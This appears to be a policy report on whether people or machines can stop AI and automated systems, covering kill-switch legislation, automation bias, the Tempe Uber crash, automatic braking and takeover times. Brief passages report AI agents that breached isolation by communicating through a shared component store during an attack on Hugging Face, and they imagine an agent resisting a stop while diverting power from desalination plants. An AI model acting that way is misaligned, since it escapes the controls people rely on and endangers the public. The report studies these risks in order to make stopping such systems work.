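| Incidents in which a stop was possible but absent | Legal authority missing | Technology missing | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
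| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| System that does not act independently | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| System that assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic system | 5 | 30 | 14% |

In this report, agentic systems are those that pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision, including software, self-driving cars and patrol robots. A new legal power would not have stopped most of them unless somebody had also built a way to stop them.

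Counting deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps raises the share of gaps classed as legal. Perez adopted this rule because he thinks victims mainly lacked a law requiring someone to act and a remedy that works across borders. He acknowledges that reliably screening such content before publication isn't technically feasible, so another researcher might call many of these gaps technical. Reclassifying 190 of the 506 cases as technical would make the two categories equal. Such content is common in the database, so the legal majority is less certain than it appears.

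Some of the judgements are less reliable than others. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded the incidents, and Perez resolved their disagreements. Before he did, the models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of cases, but on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. He has no agreement figure for the division into legal and technical gaps. When he re-examined 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, he changed five. It is also hard to decide what counts as a "stop". Perez counts Uber's suspension of testing after the death in Tempe, but not the mall's decision to withdraw its robots within days of the collision with the child.

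The database also contains only reported incidents, and a stop that prevents harm is unlikely to make the news. The 80% figure therefore does not measure how often people fail to stop AI in general. The same bias affects the count of 340 incidents in which a stop was available and nobody used it. Combined with the 241 stops, that count implies that people used an available stop in about two in five cases. The true rate is probably higher, but the figure is a reason to doubt that giving people the authority to stop a system is enough.

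### Thierer's objection

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, believes that a mandatory switch would make people feel safer than they are. He argues in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* that the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a law in time to stop a cyber intrusion. He says the law could also create "a sort of false baseline of safety", with companies doing only what the regulations require when they would otherwise have competed to be safer.

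He also expects misuse, because a government that can switch off an information system can silence speech, which raises First Amendment problems. Reason notes that a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" failed partly because of such fears. Thierer adds that American rules would burden American developers without binding their Chinese competitors.

Lieu answers concerns about competition by saying that brakes let cars go fast. Mark Beall, president of The AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, expects developers who can shut down their agents to release products sooner and win more customers. If he is right, though, developers already have a commercial reason to build a shutdown switch. Lieu also says his bill would not dictate how companies build their models, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*.

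The reply on misuse is stronger. The U.S. government has already taken a model offline without a kill-switch law, so rejecting the bill would not remove that danger. The bill in the U.S. Congress would provide for court review and require the Secretary of Homeland Security to report each order to Congress. When writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model or moving its work to a backup system. But the bill would leave the export-control power in place, so officials who disliked the bill's conditions could still use that older power instead.

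The leading developers' own safety promises don't cover models already in use, which suggests that a legal minimum would add something. Nobody has good evidence on whether companies would stop improving once they met that minimum. Much would depend on whether anyone tested the stop switches.

Other critics, a group of lawyers and technologists writing in a University of Florida commentary (2026), call for rigorous testing, security by design and resilience instead of a switch. An opinion article in CyberScoop, *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, warns that mandatory switches would endanger critical infrastructure. The Clipper Chip was a 1990s encryption device with built-in access for the American government. The Indian Express (2026) describes a related worry, that hackers could take over a switch built into the software. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu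 is also drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, so he does not treat testing as an alternative to a switch. The security risk is harder to answer, because a command that can shut down a widely used system is an obvious target for attackers.

### The facts on which this view depends

Whether a right to stop protects people depends first on how quickly the harm builds up. Someone must be able to notice the harm, understand it and act while enough of the damage is still preventable. It also depends on whether the manufacturer would have left the stop out, or let it fall into disrepair, without a legal requirement. The argument that legal authority protects people depends on their holding back because they don't know whether they may act, and on their using the power once they have it. The stop must also halt every part of the system that could go on doing harm, without creating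 a new danger.

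## The view that the right is empty and moves blame

People who doubt the value of a right to stop AI systems point to cases in which someone could have stopped a system and did not. They blame the job more than the person. They argue that people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works, so a law that relies on them to do so protects nobody and provides someone to blame afterwards.

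### From automation to blame in four steps

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the first part of this argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, which leaves the operator with the rare, hard cases. They often automate because they think people are unreliable, but then depend on those same people when the machine fails.

The second step, also hers, is that people who watch a machine that seldom needs help stop watching closely, and people who seldom do a task by hand get worse at it. Later research supports the point about attention. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, cites evidence of complacency from simulated industrial plants, air traffic control, aviation crashes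 and the grounding of a passenger ship. People are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail, so supervision can get worse as a machine becomes more reliable.

Third, lawmakers count the person as a safeguard anyway. Ben Green concluded from the forty-one policies he studied on government algorithms that people mostly cannot do the oversight the policies require, and that the policies help agencies justify using flawed algorithms. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price call a related mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Legislators who worry about a machine's weaknesses add a person as if the pair would have the strengths of both, but in practice the combination has problems of its own.

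Finally, the person takes the blame for the failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, an operator with little real control can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The stop provisions do little to prevent this because, as Perez notes, they rarely settle who is accountable if nobody acts in time.

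This last step needs its own evidence, because a person can fail at a nearly impossible task without anyone holding them responsible.

### Does it help to know about automation bias?

The EU AI Act partly addresses the second step by requiring that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025), this appears to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and automation bias is the only one the Act names.

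Laux and Ruschemeier, who are legal scholars, report no experiment on whether awareness of automation bias changes what people do, but they give reasons to doubt that it does. Psychologists understand automation bias mainly as a problem of attention, and its suspected causes include tiredness, workload, difficult tasks and poorly designed screens. A paragraph in the instructions changes none of these. The Act places the explicit duty only on the provider, which designs the screen, but the deployer decides how long shifts are and how many cases each person handles.

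Laux and Ruschemeier fear that providers will think a printed notice satisfies the duty. They argue that the duty demands more, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and that deployers share it through their own duty to assign competent, trained and supported people. No court has ruled on this because neither duty applies yet.

Enforcement would be difficult even on the stricter reading. One wrong decision does not prove that the overseer was biased, and often nobody knows what the right decision was. Suppose a recruitment program invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the provider's own fairness threshold of 80%, yet an overseer may reasonably conclude that the selection was fair. If the overseer lets the result stand, a court can hardly tell whether the reason was judgement or automation bias. Laux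 and Ruschemeier think expert witnesses would have to examine the working conditions, for example by checking time stamps for decisions made too fast.

A provider could also overcorrect. If a system constantly warns that its results may be wrong, people may reject correct results or, if they have a stop button, stop the system needlessly. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that technical standards should refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI. The best evidence would come from testing each oversight arrangement with the people who have to operate it, but they expect lawmakers to find that too expensive to require for every high-risk system.

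The Act may reward a company for having a person present. One exemption from the high-risk category covers certain systems that are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". The provider itself decides whether its system qualifies. If it does, Article 14 does not apply, although the reviewer may defer to the system just as much.

### The crash in Tempe

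At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own experimental driving system, which had been in control for about 19 minutes. One employee, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat to supervise the system.

The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and from a camera that faced the operator.

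| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Classification changes between unknown object, vehicle and bicycle; predicted path stays clear of the car | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's path; system plans to steer around it | Looking down |
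| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; one-second suppression of braking begins, with no alert | Looking down |
| About 1 | Suppression continues | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Suppression ends; alert sounds as the system starts a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the operator takes the wheel | Steers left |
| 0 | Car hits Herzberg at 39 mph | Has not braked |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

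The software had detected Herzberg early enough but could not predict her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not use them to determine that she was crossing the road. Uber's engineers had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them.

Uber added the one-second delay deliberately because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. When avoiding a collision required very hard braking, the software waited while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. If the danger remained, it braked hard only when that would avoid the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the operator as the "primary countermeasure" in these emergencies. This is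 almost exactly Bainbridge's first step, since the car did all the ordinary driving and left the operator the situations it couldn't handle.

Removing the delay would not have prevented the collision. The software also limited how quickly braking could build up, and by a rough calculation the car would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph if it had begun braking 1.2 seconds before impact. The system lost far more time in the preceding four seconds, when it was tracking her without predicting her path.

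### Was time short, or was attention absent?

The alert gave Vasquez a fifth of a second, which is too short for anyone to react. But she was supposed to be watching the road, so her time to react began when Herzberg became visible.

The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, 243 feet from the point of collision. Nothing blocked the view, and investigators who visited at night found the streetlights lit the road well enough. The NTSB calculated that full braking within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve would have stopped the car in time. The actual limit seems to have been later, because the calculation appears to subtract the whole 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop, as if it kept its speed while braking. The car needed about 70 feet to stop from 44 mph, which left about 170 feet, or 2.7 seconds, to notice Herzberg, understand the danger and start braking.

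An attentive operator would therefore probably have had enough time, as the NTSB concluded, but little to spare. The average takeover time that Zhang and colleagues found, 2.72 seconds, would have taken all the available time. But an operator already watching the road, with hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake as Uber required, should have been quicker.

Vasquez was not watching the road, and her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the console, and looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. She told investigators she had been attending to the tablet operators used to log events, but its records showed no interaction at that point. She steered within about a second of looking up, which is fast but was far too late.

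Earlier on the same trip, the system had warned her that it was about to disengage, and she took control three seconds later. If it had also warned her when the radar first detected Herzberg, and she had responded as quickly, she would have had time to stop. The software gave no warning then because it did not yet predict a collision.

The Tempe crash is therefore poor evidence that people cannot react fast enough, but better evidence that they stop paying attention. The NTSB regarded Vasquez's long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. She had completed that route 73 times with the system driving, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. A sceptic can fairly reply that watching television at work is a choice and needs no psychological theory to explain it, but Vasquez wasn't the only operator who broke the rules. In the eleven months to February 2018, Uber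 caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, even though supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings.

Training hadn't prevented this. Vasquez had completed a three-week course that covered the system's limitations and the routines meant to keep operators alert. One case cannot settle whether awareness works in general, but it shows why the EU provision might achieve little if companies only tell people about the problem.

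### Who answered for the death

Herzberg's death led to a criminal conviction for the operator and no criminal charge against the company.

The local prosecutor had worked with Uber before, so another county decided whether to charge the company. On 4 March 2019, in a short letter, the Yavapai County Attorney (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that the office gave no further reasons. But Shepardson and Somerville (2019) reported in *Uber not criminally liable in fatal 2018 Arizona self-driving crash* that the county attorney's office recommended that the police investigate the operator further.

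Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment on 28 July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023). The broadcaster KTNV reported that the offence would become a misdemeanour if she completed probation. She also had to pay restitution. The county attorney, Rachel Mitchell, said when she announced the plea that safety must be a driver's first priority whatever technology the car has, as quoted in Armstrong & Getty's *Backup Driver Of Self-Driving Uber Pleads Guilty In Pedestrian Death Case* (2023).

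The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency contributed to the crash. About five months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The NTSB's other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

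Arizona's rules illustrate the third step of the argument. An order that the governor signed on 1 March 2018 required a company testing a car with nobody inside to declare that the car could reach a reasonably safe state if the system failed. A company that put a person in the car didn't have to make that declaration, and the order set no other safety requirements specific to automated cars.

The outcome fits Elish's pattern, but Vasquez is not the best example of a moral crumple zone. She had real control of the car, probably had time to use it, and was breaking a company rule. A stronger example would be an operator who was watching carefully and still had no chance to prevent a crash. There is good evidence that the law treated Vasquez and Uber unequally. Uber may have escaped charges because there was an operator to hold responsible, but the prosecutor gave no reasons, so this is only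 a plausible guess.

### A reason to redesign the job

Defenders of the right can accept most of this and still object to the conclusion. If people fail because someone designed their job badly, the obvious remedy is to design it better. Taking Vasquez out of that car without improving its software would have left nobody to stop it.

Uber did redesign the role when it resumed testing on public roads in December 2018. Each car again carried two people, and a camera system alerted them within seconds if the one in the driver's seat looked away. Uber removed the one-second delay and let the car brake hard even when braking could only soften a collision. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on. Before the crash, Uber had disabled that system during automated driving, partly because Uber's and Volvo's radars could interfere. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, its braking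 avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the others.

The NTSB said only that adding the second operator and the monitoring "begins to address" the failures of supervision. By then Uber was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so a clean record there would be weak evidence of safety in harder conditions. The largest measured improvement came from the revised software, which in Uber's own simulation of the crash began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact, without help from the operator.

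Redesign is also harder outside a test programme. A company can pay a second employee to sit in a test car, but a carmaker cannot supply one to every customer. The NTSB has found driver inattention and overreliance on automation in crashes of Level 2 cars too.

The critics are closer to this reply than the word "empty" suggests. Crootof, Kaminski and Price want legislators to regulate the person and the machine as one system and to be clear about what the person is there to do. Green wants agencies to show evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they rely on it. Both proposals would let stop buttons remain, but would prevent a company or an agency from citing one as proof of safety when nobody has tested whether people can use it.

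### When the critics are right

The right is empty if people in the role usually miss the danger or see it too late, even with reasonable training and a decent warning. Measurements can establish this for a particular system. Showing that the right moves blame requires different evidence. The person's presence must have let the company omit another safeguard or avoid a penalty, and the person must have had less control over the outcome than the blame implied.

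## The view that the machine should stop itself

If people often can't stop a machine in time, the law could require the machine to stop itself. Supporters of this view want an automatic stop wherever a hazard develops faster than people can react, and advance limits on what the system may do. People would still do the slower work of supervising the system, finding out why it stopped and deciding when it may run again.

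Perez thinks some systems should stop themselves, because he regards the person as the weakest part of the arrangement. The EU AI Act puts more emphasis on the stop button, which appears in a binding article, than on built-in constraints, which appear only in a recital.

Besides speed, another argument for automatic stops is that people fail to act even when they are able and required to. Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation report that pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable approaches (landings that are going wrong), although the rules require them to climb away and try again.

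### Limits set in advance

Perez takes the idea of prior limits from the railways. No rule can shorten the distance a train needs to stop, but speed limits, spacing and brake standards can make that distance sufficient. Under steady braking, the distance grows with the square of the speed:

stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

A train travelling at 30 metres per second that slows by half a metre per second every second needs 900 metres to stop. At half the speed, it needs 225 metres. Signals that let only one train at a time onto each stretch of line help keep its stopping distance clear.

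Railways also automated some stops. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules, the guard of a stalled train had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, laying detonators to warn the next driver. As trains got faster, the guard had to walk further, and the method became impractical. A crew can now clip a wire across the rails. The signalling system then treats the section as occupied and turns the signals to danger without anyone having to decide.

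The 1898 rules also covered a breakdown in communication. A driver who ran over a detonator and then received no further signal had to treat the silence as a danger signal. Engineers often design chemical plants on the same principle, so that a loss of power or signal moves the process towards a safe state. Researchers have similarly proposed AI processors that stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews their authorisation.

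For software, a limit on the rate of action does the job of a speed limit:

largest loss = permitted rate × time needed to stop

In the earlier example of the program that pays suppliers, stopping a payment took 50 seconds. If the company can afford to lose £5,000, it should let the program send no more than £100 a second. At £10 a second, people would have more than eight minutes to stop it before losing that much. The company can enforce this limit outside the AI model, because a language model's output has no effect until ordinary software carries it out. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project, which publishes a standard list of software risks, advises developers to give an AI application only the permissions its task requires.

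Such limits have a downside, since a payment cap delays legitimate payments too. They can also fail. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July from one another, but they communicated through a shared store of software components that they were supposed to read, not change.

Vincent Conitzer, whose work Perez discusses, proposes building the automatic stop into the AI's goals by making its main goal to be switched off. A weak system could not achieve this, so it would pursue its second goal, the useful work assigned to it. A system capable enough to defeat its containment would shut itself down. Even if developers could build this, the scheme would rely on them to stop making stronger systems afterward, which no engineer can guarantee.

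### Preparing for a stop that fails

Perez divides his proposals into two layers, modeled on climate policy, which tries both to limit warming and to prepare for the warming that happens anyway. The first layer, risk reduction, is meant to ensure that a dangerous system can be stopped. Companies would have to maintain a working stop at each place where an agent can be halted, including the servers and processors that current laws leave out. A public authority could order an emergency stop at that level, and regulators and independent evaluators would have a right to the evidence they need to decide on one.

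The second layer, adaptation, is for stops that come too late, halt only part of the system or meet resistance from it. It includes backup ways to stop the system, measures to contain and repair the damage, and fallbacks that do not depend on AI. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity from the desalination plants supplying most of a country's drinking water. The plants would take days to recover even after the agent was halted, so the country would need another source of water in the meantime. A similar loss occurred without AI in early September 2026, when a bloom of cyanobacteria shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity.

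Chemical plants already combine several layers of protection. If an operator does not respond to an alarm, sensors can trigger an automatic shutdown, and relief valves and physical containment serve as further backups. But an automatic stop that runs on software gives attackers another target. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware written to reprogram its safety controllers. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

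After a stop, people have to decide when the system can run again, and they can do this well because they have time to examine evidence. When the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 787 in 2013 after two battery incidents, it set no date for the aircraft's return. Airlines could resume flights once they had modified the battery system by an approved method.

Herrmann also argues that people should need to check an automated process only on particular occasions, rather than monitor it constantly, and that a system which needs frequent correction should be reconfigured or replaced. This doesn't entirely solve Bainbridge's problem, since supervisors still get the rare, difficult cases, but they would have more than a few seconds to deal with them.

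### How a car decides to brake

Automatic emergency braking is a good test of this view because it acts within seconds and millions of cars have it. Sensors track objects ahead, and software estimates whether the car is about to hit one. Designs vary, but a basic measure is the time to collision, which is the distance to the object divided by the closing speed.

A car travelling at 20 metres per second, about 45 mph, towards a stationary vehicle needs 25 metres to stop if it can slow by 8 metres per second per second. An automatic braking system can therefore wait until 1.25 seconds before impact and still avoid the collision, ignoring the short delay in the brakes. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react must start reacting 55 metres away, or 2.75 seconds before impact. If the driver has not started reacting by then, the system still has 1.5 seconds in which it can brake and avoid the collision.

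The system usually warns the driver first. If the driver does not respond, it applies the brakes itself, a function called crash-imminent braking. If the driver brakes too gently, dynamic brake support adds force.

The designer has to choose how certain the system must be before it brakes. If *p* is the probability of a collision, braking is worthwhile when:

*p* × harm of the collision > (1 − *p*) × harm of braking needlessly

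If a collision is ten times as harmful as a needless stop, the car should brake whenever the probability of a collision exceeds one in eleven, or about 9%. But at that threshold it would brake needlessly ten times for every collision it prevented, and many drivers would switch the system off, as some truck drivers already do. A designer can require more certainty, but the system then brakes later and prevents fewer collisions. Uber dealt with this problem badly in Tempe by using a one-second delay.

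### What emergency braking has achieved

The largest study comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which the US road safety regulator and carmakers share data. For *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), nine manufacturers supplied equipment records for 98 million vehicles. MITRE, the non-profit research organisation that runs the partnership, matched these records with police reports on 21.2 million crashes in 16 states. Carmakers have an interest in a good result and helped direct the research, though MITRE did the analysis.

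Nobody knew how far each car had been driven, so the researchers could not simply compare crashes per mile. They used a method called quasi-induced exposure, which compares how often cars ran into the vehicle ahead with how often another vehicle hit them from behind. A car's own emergency braking should make little difference to the second number, which therefore stands in for time spent in traffic:

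reduction = 1 − (striking ÷ struck, with the system) ÷ (striking ÷ struck, without it)

PARTS reported that the system reduced crashes into the vehicle ahead by 49%, after adjusting for differences such as driver age, weather and speed limit. This means that if cars without the system hit the vehicle ahead 1,000 times for every 1,000 times they are hit from behind, cars with it do so 510 times. The reduction was 46% for model years 2015–2017 and 52% for 2021–2023. For crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles, it was only 9%.

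A second analysis in November, PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), found that emergency braking prevented 55.3% of rear-end crashes with moderate or worse injuries, compared with 49.1% of all rear-end crashes. It reduced pedestrian crashes by 8.5%, but there were too few cases to tell whether the reduction varied with injury severity. This analysis used the same vehicles and largely the same method as the first, so it isn't independent confirmation.

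These results do not isolate the effect of a machine stopping itself. Every car with emergency braking in the study also had a collision warning, so drivers who heard the warning and braked must have prevented some of the crashes. PARTS also could not tell whether emergency braking was switched on when a car crashed. If some drivers had turned it off, the effect of a working system is larger than the study found.

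The results for lane systems come closer to separating the effect of a warning from that of an intervention. Cars that only warned a driver who was leaving the lane had no significant reduction in single-vehicle crashes off the road, while those that also briefly steered back had 5.3% fewer. The gap is small, and the two groups of cars may differ in other ways, but it fits the claim that intervening is more effective than only warning.

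### The cost of unwanted braking

A car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit by the one behind. CarExpert's *Yes, this safety tech has really reduced car crashes* mentions reports of such "phantom" braking in some models but does not say how often it happens. Australia nevertheless made emergency braking mandatory for every new car sold there from March 2025.

PARTS's method could conceal some of this harm. If phantom braking causes rear-end collisions, equipped cars are hit from behind more often, and the formula makes the system look more effective than it is. The distortion is probably modest. If unwanted braking made equipped cars 5% more likely to be hit, the true reduction in striking crashes would be about 46% instead of 49%. To account for the entire 49% reduction, it would have to make them almost twice as likely to be hit. But crash reports leave out needless stops that don't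 cause a crash, and those may persuade a driver to switch the system off.

### When the machine is wrong

In *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024), the safety researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods raise the more general objection that an automated system acts on its model of the world and cannot detect when that model is false. It may then do what would be right in a situation that doesn't exist. The danger is greatest when the system is also strong, meaning it has the authority to act against the people in charge, and silent, meaning it gives them little sign of what it is doing or will do next. Their main example is the Boeing 737 MAX, in which software acting on data from a faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down despite the pilots' efforts to raise it.

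An automatic stop also has this kind of authority. If a car mistakes a harmless object for an obstacle and brakes on a motorway, the driver has almost no time to work out why. More sensors can make the mistake rarer, but Dekker and Woods warn against treating each accident as an isolated fault to be fixed separately. They want engineers to plan for the whole pattern of such accidents by testing what happens when powerful automation does the wrong thing, and whether people can notice this and redirect the automation.

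Giving no visible response to an alarm can be dangerous even when a system is working as designed. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage of a London Underground train at Holland Park station, and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw no response and could not open the doors, so about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track.

Supporters of automatic stops can reply that people misjudge situations too, so automatic stops should be compared with what drivers actually do. By that standard, emergency braking does well, at least when the hazard is a vehicle ahead. Such a system can only slow the car, and it acts for only a few seconds, so a mistake has less time to do harm than one the system keeps repeating. Engineers can have the system tell the driver why it braked, but in an emergency lasting one second the explanation will come too late to help.

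This argument is a good defence of a brief stop that leaves the system in a safe state. It is much weaker as a defence of automation that keeps control, or of a stop that creates a new danger. Dekker and Woods don't oppose automation as such. They demand that people be able to see and redirect it, which is compatible with an automatic brake.

### Who prevails when they disagree

An automatic stop still needs a rule on whether a person may cancel it. People who are allowed to cancel stops will sometimes cancel correct ones. Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for the tendency to reject a machine's judgement even when it is right, the reverse of automation bias. But if nobody may cancel a stop, nobody can correct the machine when it is wrong. Perez notes that certified flight-control systems can already override pilots. The EU recital calls for constraints that the system cannot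 override, but does not specify whether the overseer may override them.

One possible rule is that a call to stop always takes priority, whoever makes it. This suits machines that are safe when stationary, such as those with a protective stop that halts them when someone comes too close. But the rule cannot apply to every machine. On current British trains, a passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is at a platform, but between stations it only alerts the driver, who can continue to the next platform, where people can get out safely.

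When stopping is dangerous, the better rule depends on whether the person or the machine is more often right when they disagree. Overall crash rates can't be used to determine this, because they include the times they agreed. It is also hard to tell who was right in a disagreement. If a car brakes against the driver's wishes and nothing happens, it may have prevented a collision or braked unnecessarily.

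### The facts on which automatic stops depend

This view depends on the machine recognising the hazard more reliably than a person could in the time available. The pedestrian results show that even a mature system may not do this. The machine must also be able to reach a safe state unaided, which for an automated vehicle means a minimal risk condition. Unwanted stops must be rare and mild enough that people leave the system switched on. Limits set in advance protect people only if the system cannot get round them and if they slow the harm enough for a later stop to prevent some of it. There must also be another way to contain the damage if the automatic stop fails.

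## How long people take to resume control

All three views depend on how long a person needs to intervene. Driving researchers have timed drivers resuming control in well over a hundred experiments, nearly all in simulators. The results range from under a second to more than twenty seconds, largely because the experimenters gave drivers different amounts of time to take over and different tasks beforehand.

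### How a takeover experiment runs

*“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) describes a study at BMW whose timing method many later researchers adopted. Thirty-two employees sat in a full-size car body on a moving platform, with the road projected around them. The simulated car drove itself along a three-lane motorway at up to 120 km/h while they did a visually demanding task on a tablet or a console screen. The researchers told them that the system was flawless and that they could ignore the road unless the system alerted them.

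After about 15 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved and revealed an accident blocking the lane. At the same moment, a tone sounded and an icon lit up. Half of the drivers had 5 seconds before hitting the wreck, and the other half had 7. They could brake to a stop or move into the empty middle lane. A separate group drove the same route by hand and got no warning.

Gold and colleagues timed drivers until they had turned the wheel two degrees or pressed the brake a tenth of the way, because smaller steering movements only steady the car and lighter braking barely slows it.

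Some researchers stop measuring sooner. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, note that the international standard ends takeover time at "the start of manual driving". Some researchers take this to mean the moment the driver's hands return to the wheel, and others the first deliberate input. In the BMW experiment, drivers looked up from the task after about 0.5 seconds and touched the wheel after about 1.5 seconds, so the choice of definition alone could shorten the measured time by half a second or more.

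With 5 seconds available, drivers first braked after 2.06 seconds on average and first steered after 2.27. With 7 seconds, the averages were 3.10 and 3.65. An average driver in either group could have stopped in time. A car travelling at 120 km/h that slows by 8 metres per second every second takes 4.2 seconds to stop, but it covers only the distance it would travel in 2.1 seconds at full speed. Adding those 2.1 seconds to the average time before braking gives 4.2 seconds out of 5 for one group and 5.2 out of 7 for the other.

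### What 129 experiments found

The pooled analysis by Zhang and colleagues covers 4,556 participants. Its 520 average times to resume control range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment in which drivers saw a 60-second countdown and had little reason to hurry. One of the shortest, 0.87 seconds, came from drivers who only had to brake when a conspicuous red stop sign appeared.

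To find out what makes people slower, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, where little else differed.

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, compared with having no other task | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic on the road | +0.49 s |
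| Looking at another task with the hands free | +0.29 s |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
| Getting a request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

The results for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and the type of signal each rest on five experiments or fewer.

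Drivers also resume control faster when the situation is urgent. They averaged 2.25 seconds when a collision was typically no more than 8 seconds away, and 3.95 seconds when there was no foreseeable danger or at least 15 seconds to spare. Those averages come from different experiments, which also differed in other ways. Zhang and colleagues used a statistical model to hold the other conditions constant and estimated a smaller gap, with averages of 2.15 and 3.43 seconds.

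Comparing different experiments can reverse a result. Within the same experiment, a takeover request made drivers respond faster, but across experiments, drivers who got one averaged 2.75 seconds, compared with 2.40 for those who didn't. Level 2 drivers averaged 2.14 seconds and those at Level 3 and above averaged 2.80, but experimenters also tended to give the Level 3 drivers more time and another task to do.

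The effect of a handheld device is less certain than the table suggests, because the statistical model estimates it at only 0.56 seconds in an urgent situation. Jarosch, Gold and colleagues offer a possible explanation in *The impact of Non-Driving Related Tasks on Take-over Performance*. In the experiments they reviewed, holding something delayed people more when the situation was less urgent. It also delayed steering more than braking, since a driver can brake while holding a phone.

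The standard deviation of the 520 averages, 1.45 seconds, measures how much the averages differ between experimental conditions, not how much drivers within a condition differ. The spread between drivers can be smaller or larger. Gold and colleagues found a standard deviation between drivers of 0.34 seconds for braking with a 5-second budget and 1.33 seconds for steering with a 7-second budget. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers' times usually varied more in conditions with a longer average.

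### Drivers with no reason to hurry

Most experimenters have studied emergencies, but a Level 3 car may also hand over control for a routine reason, such as leaving the motorway. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take control when prompted, with no hazard ahead and no deadline. The median time was 4.6 seconds when drivers had been monitoring the system and 6.1 seconds when they had been reading. Individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Over to You, Automation* (2017).

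These drivers were slower partly because they did not have to hurry. Those who were monitoring had no other task to set aside, yet they took far longer than the average driver in an emergency. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between how fast a driver can take over and how fast the driver wants to. A driver with time to spare may check the mirrors or adjust the seat first.

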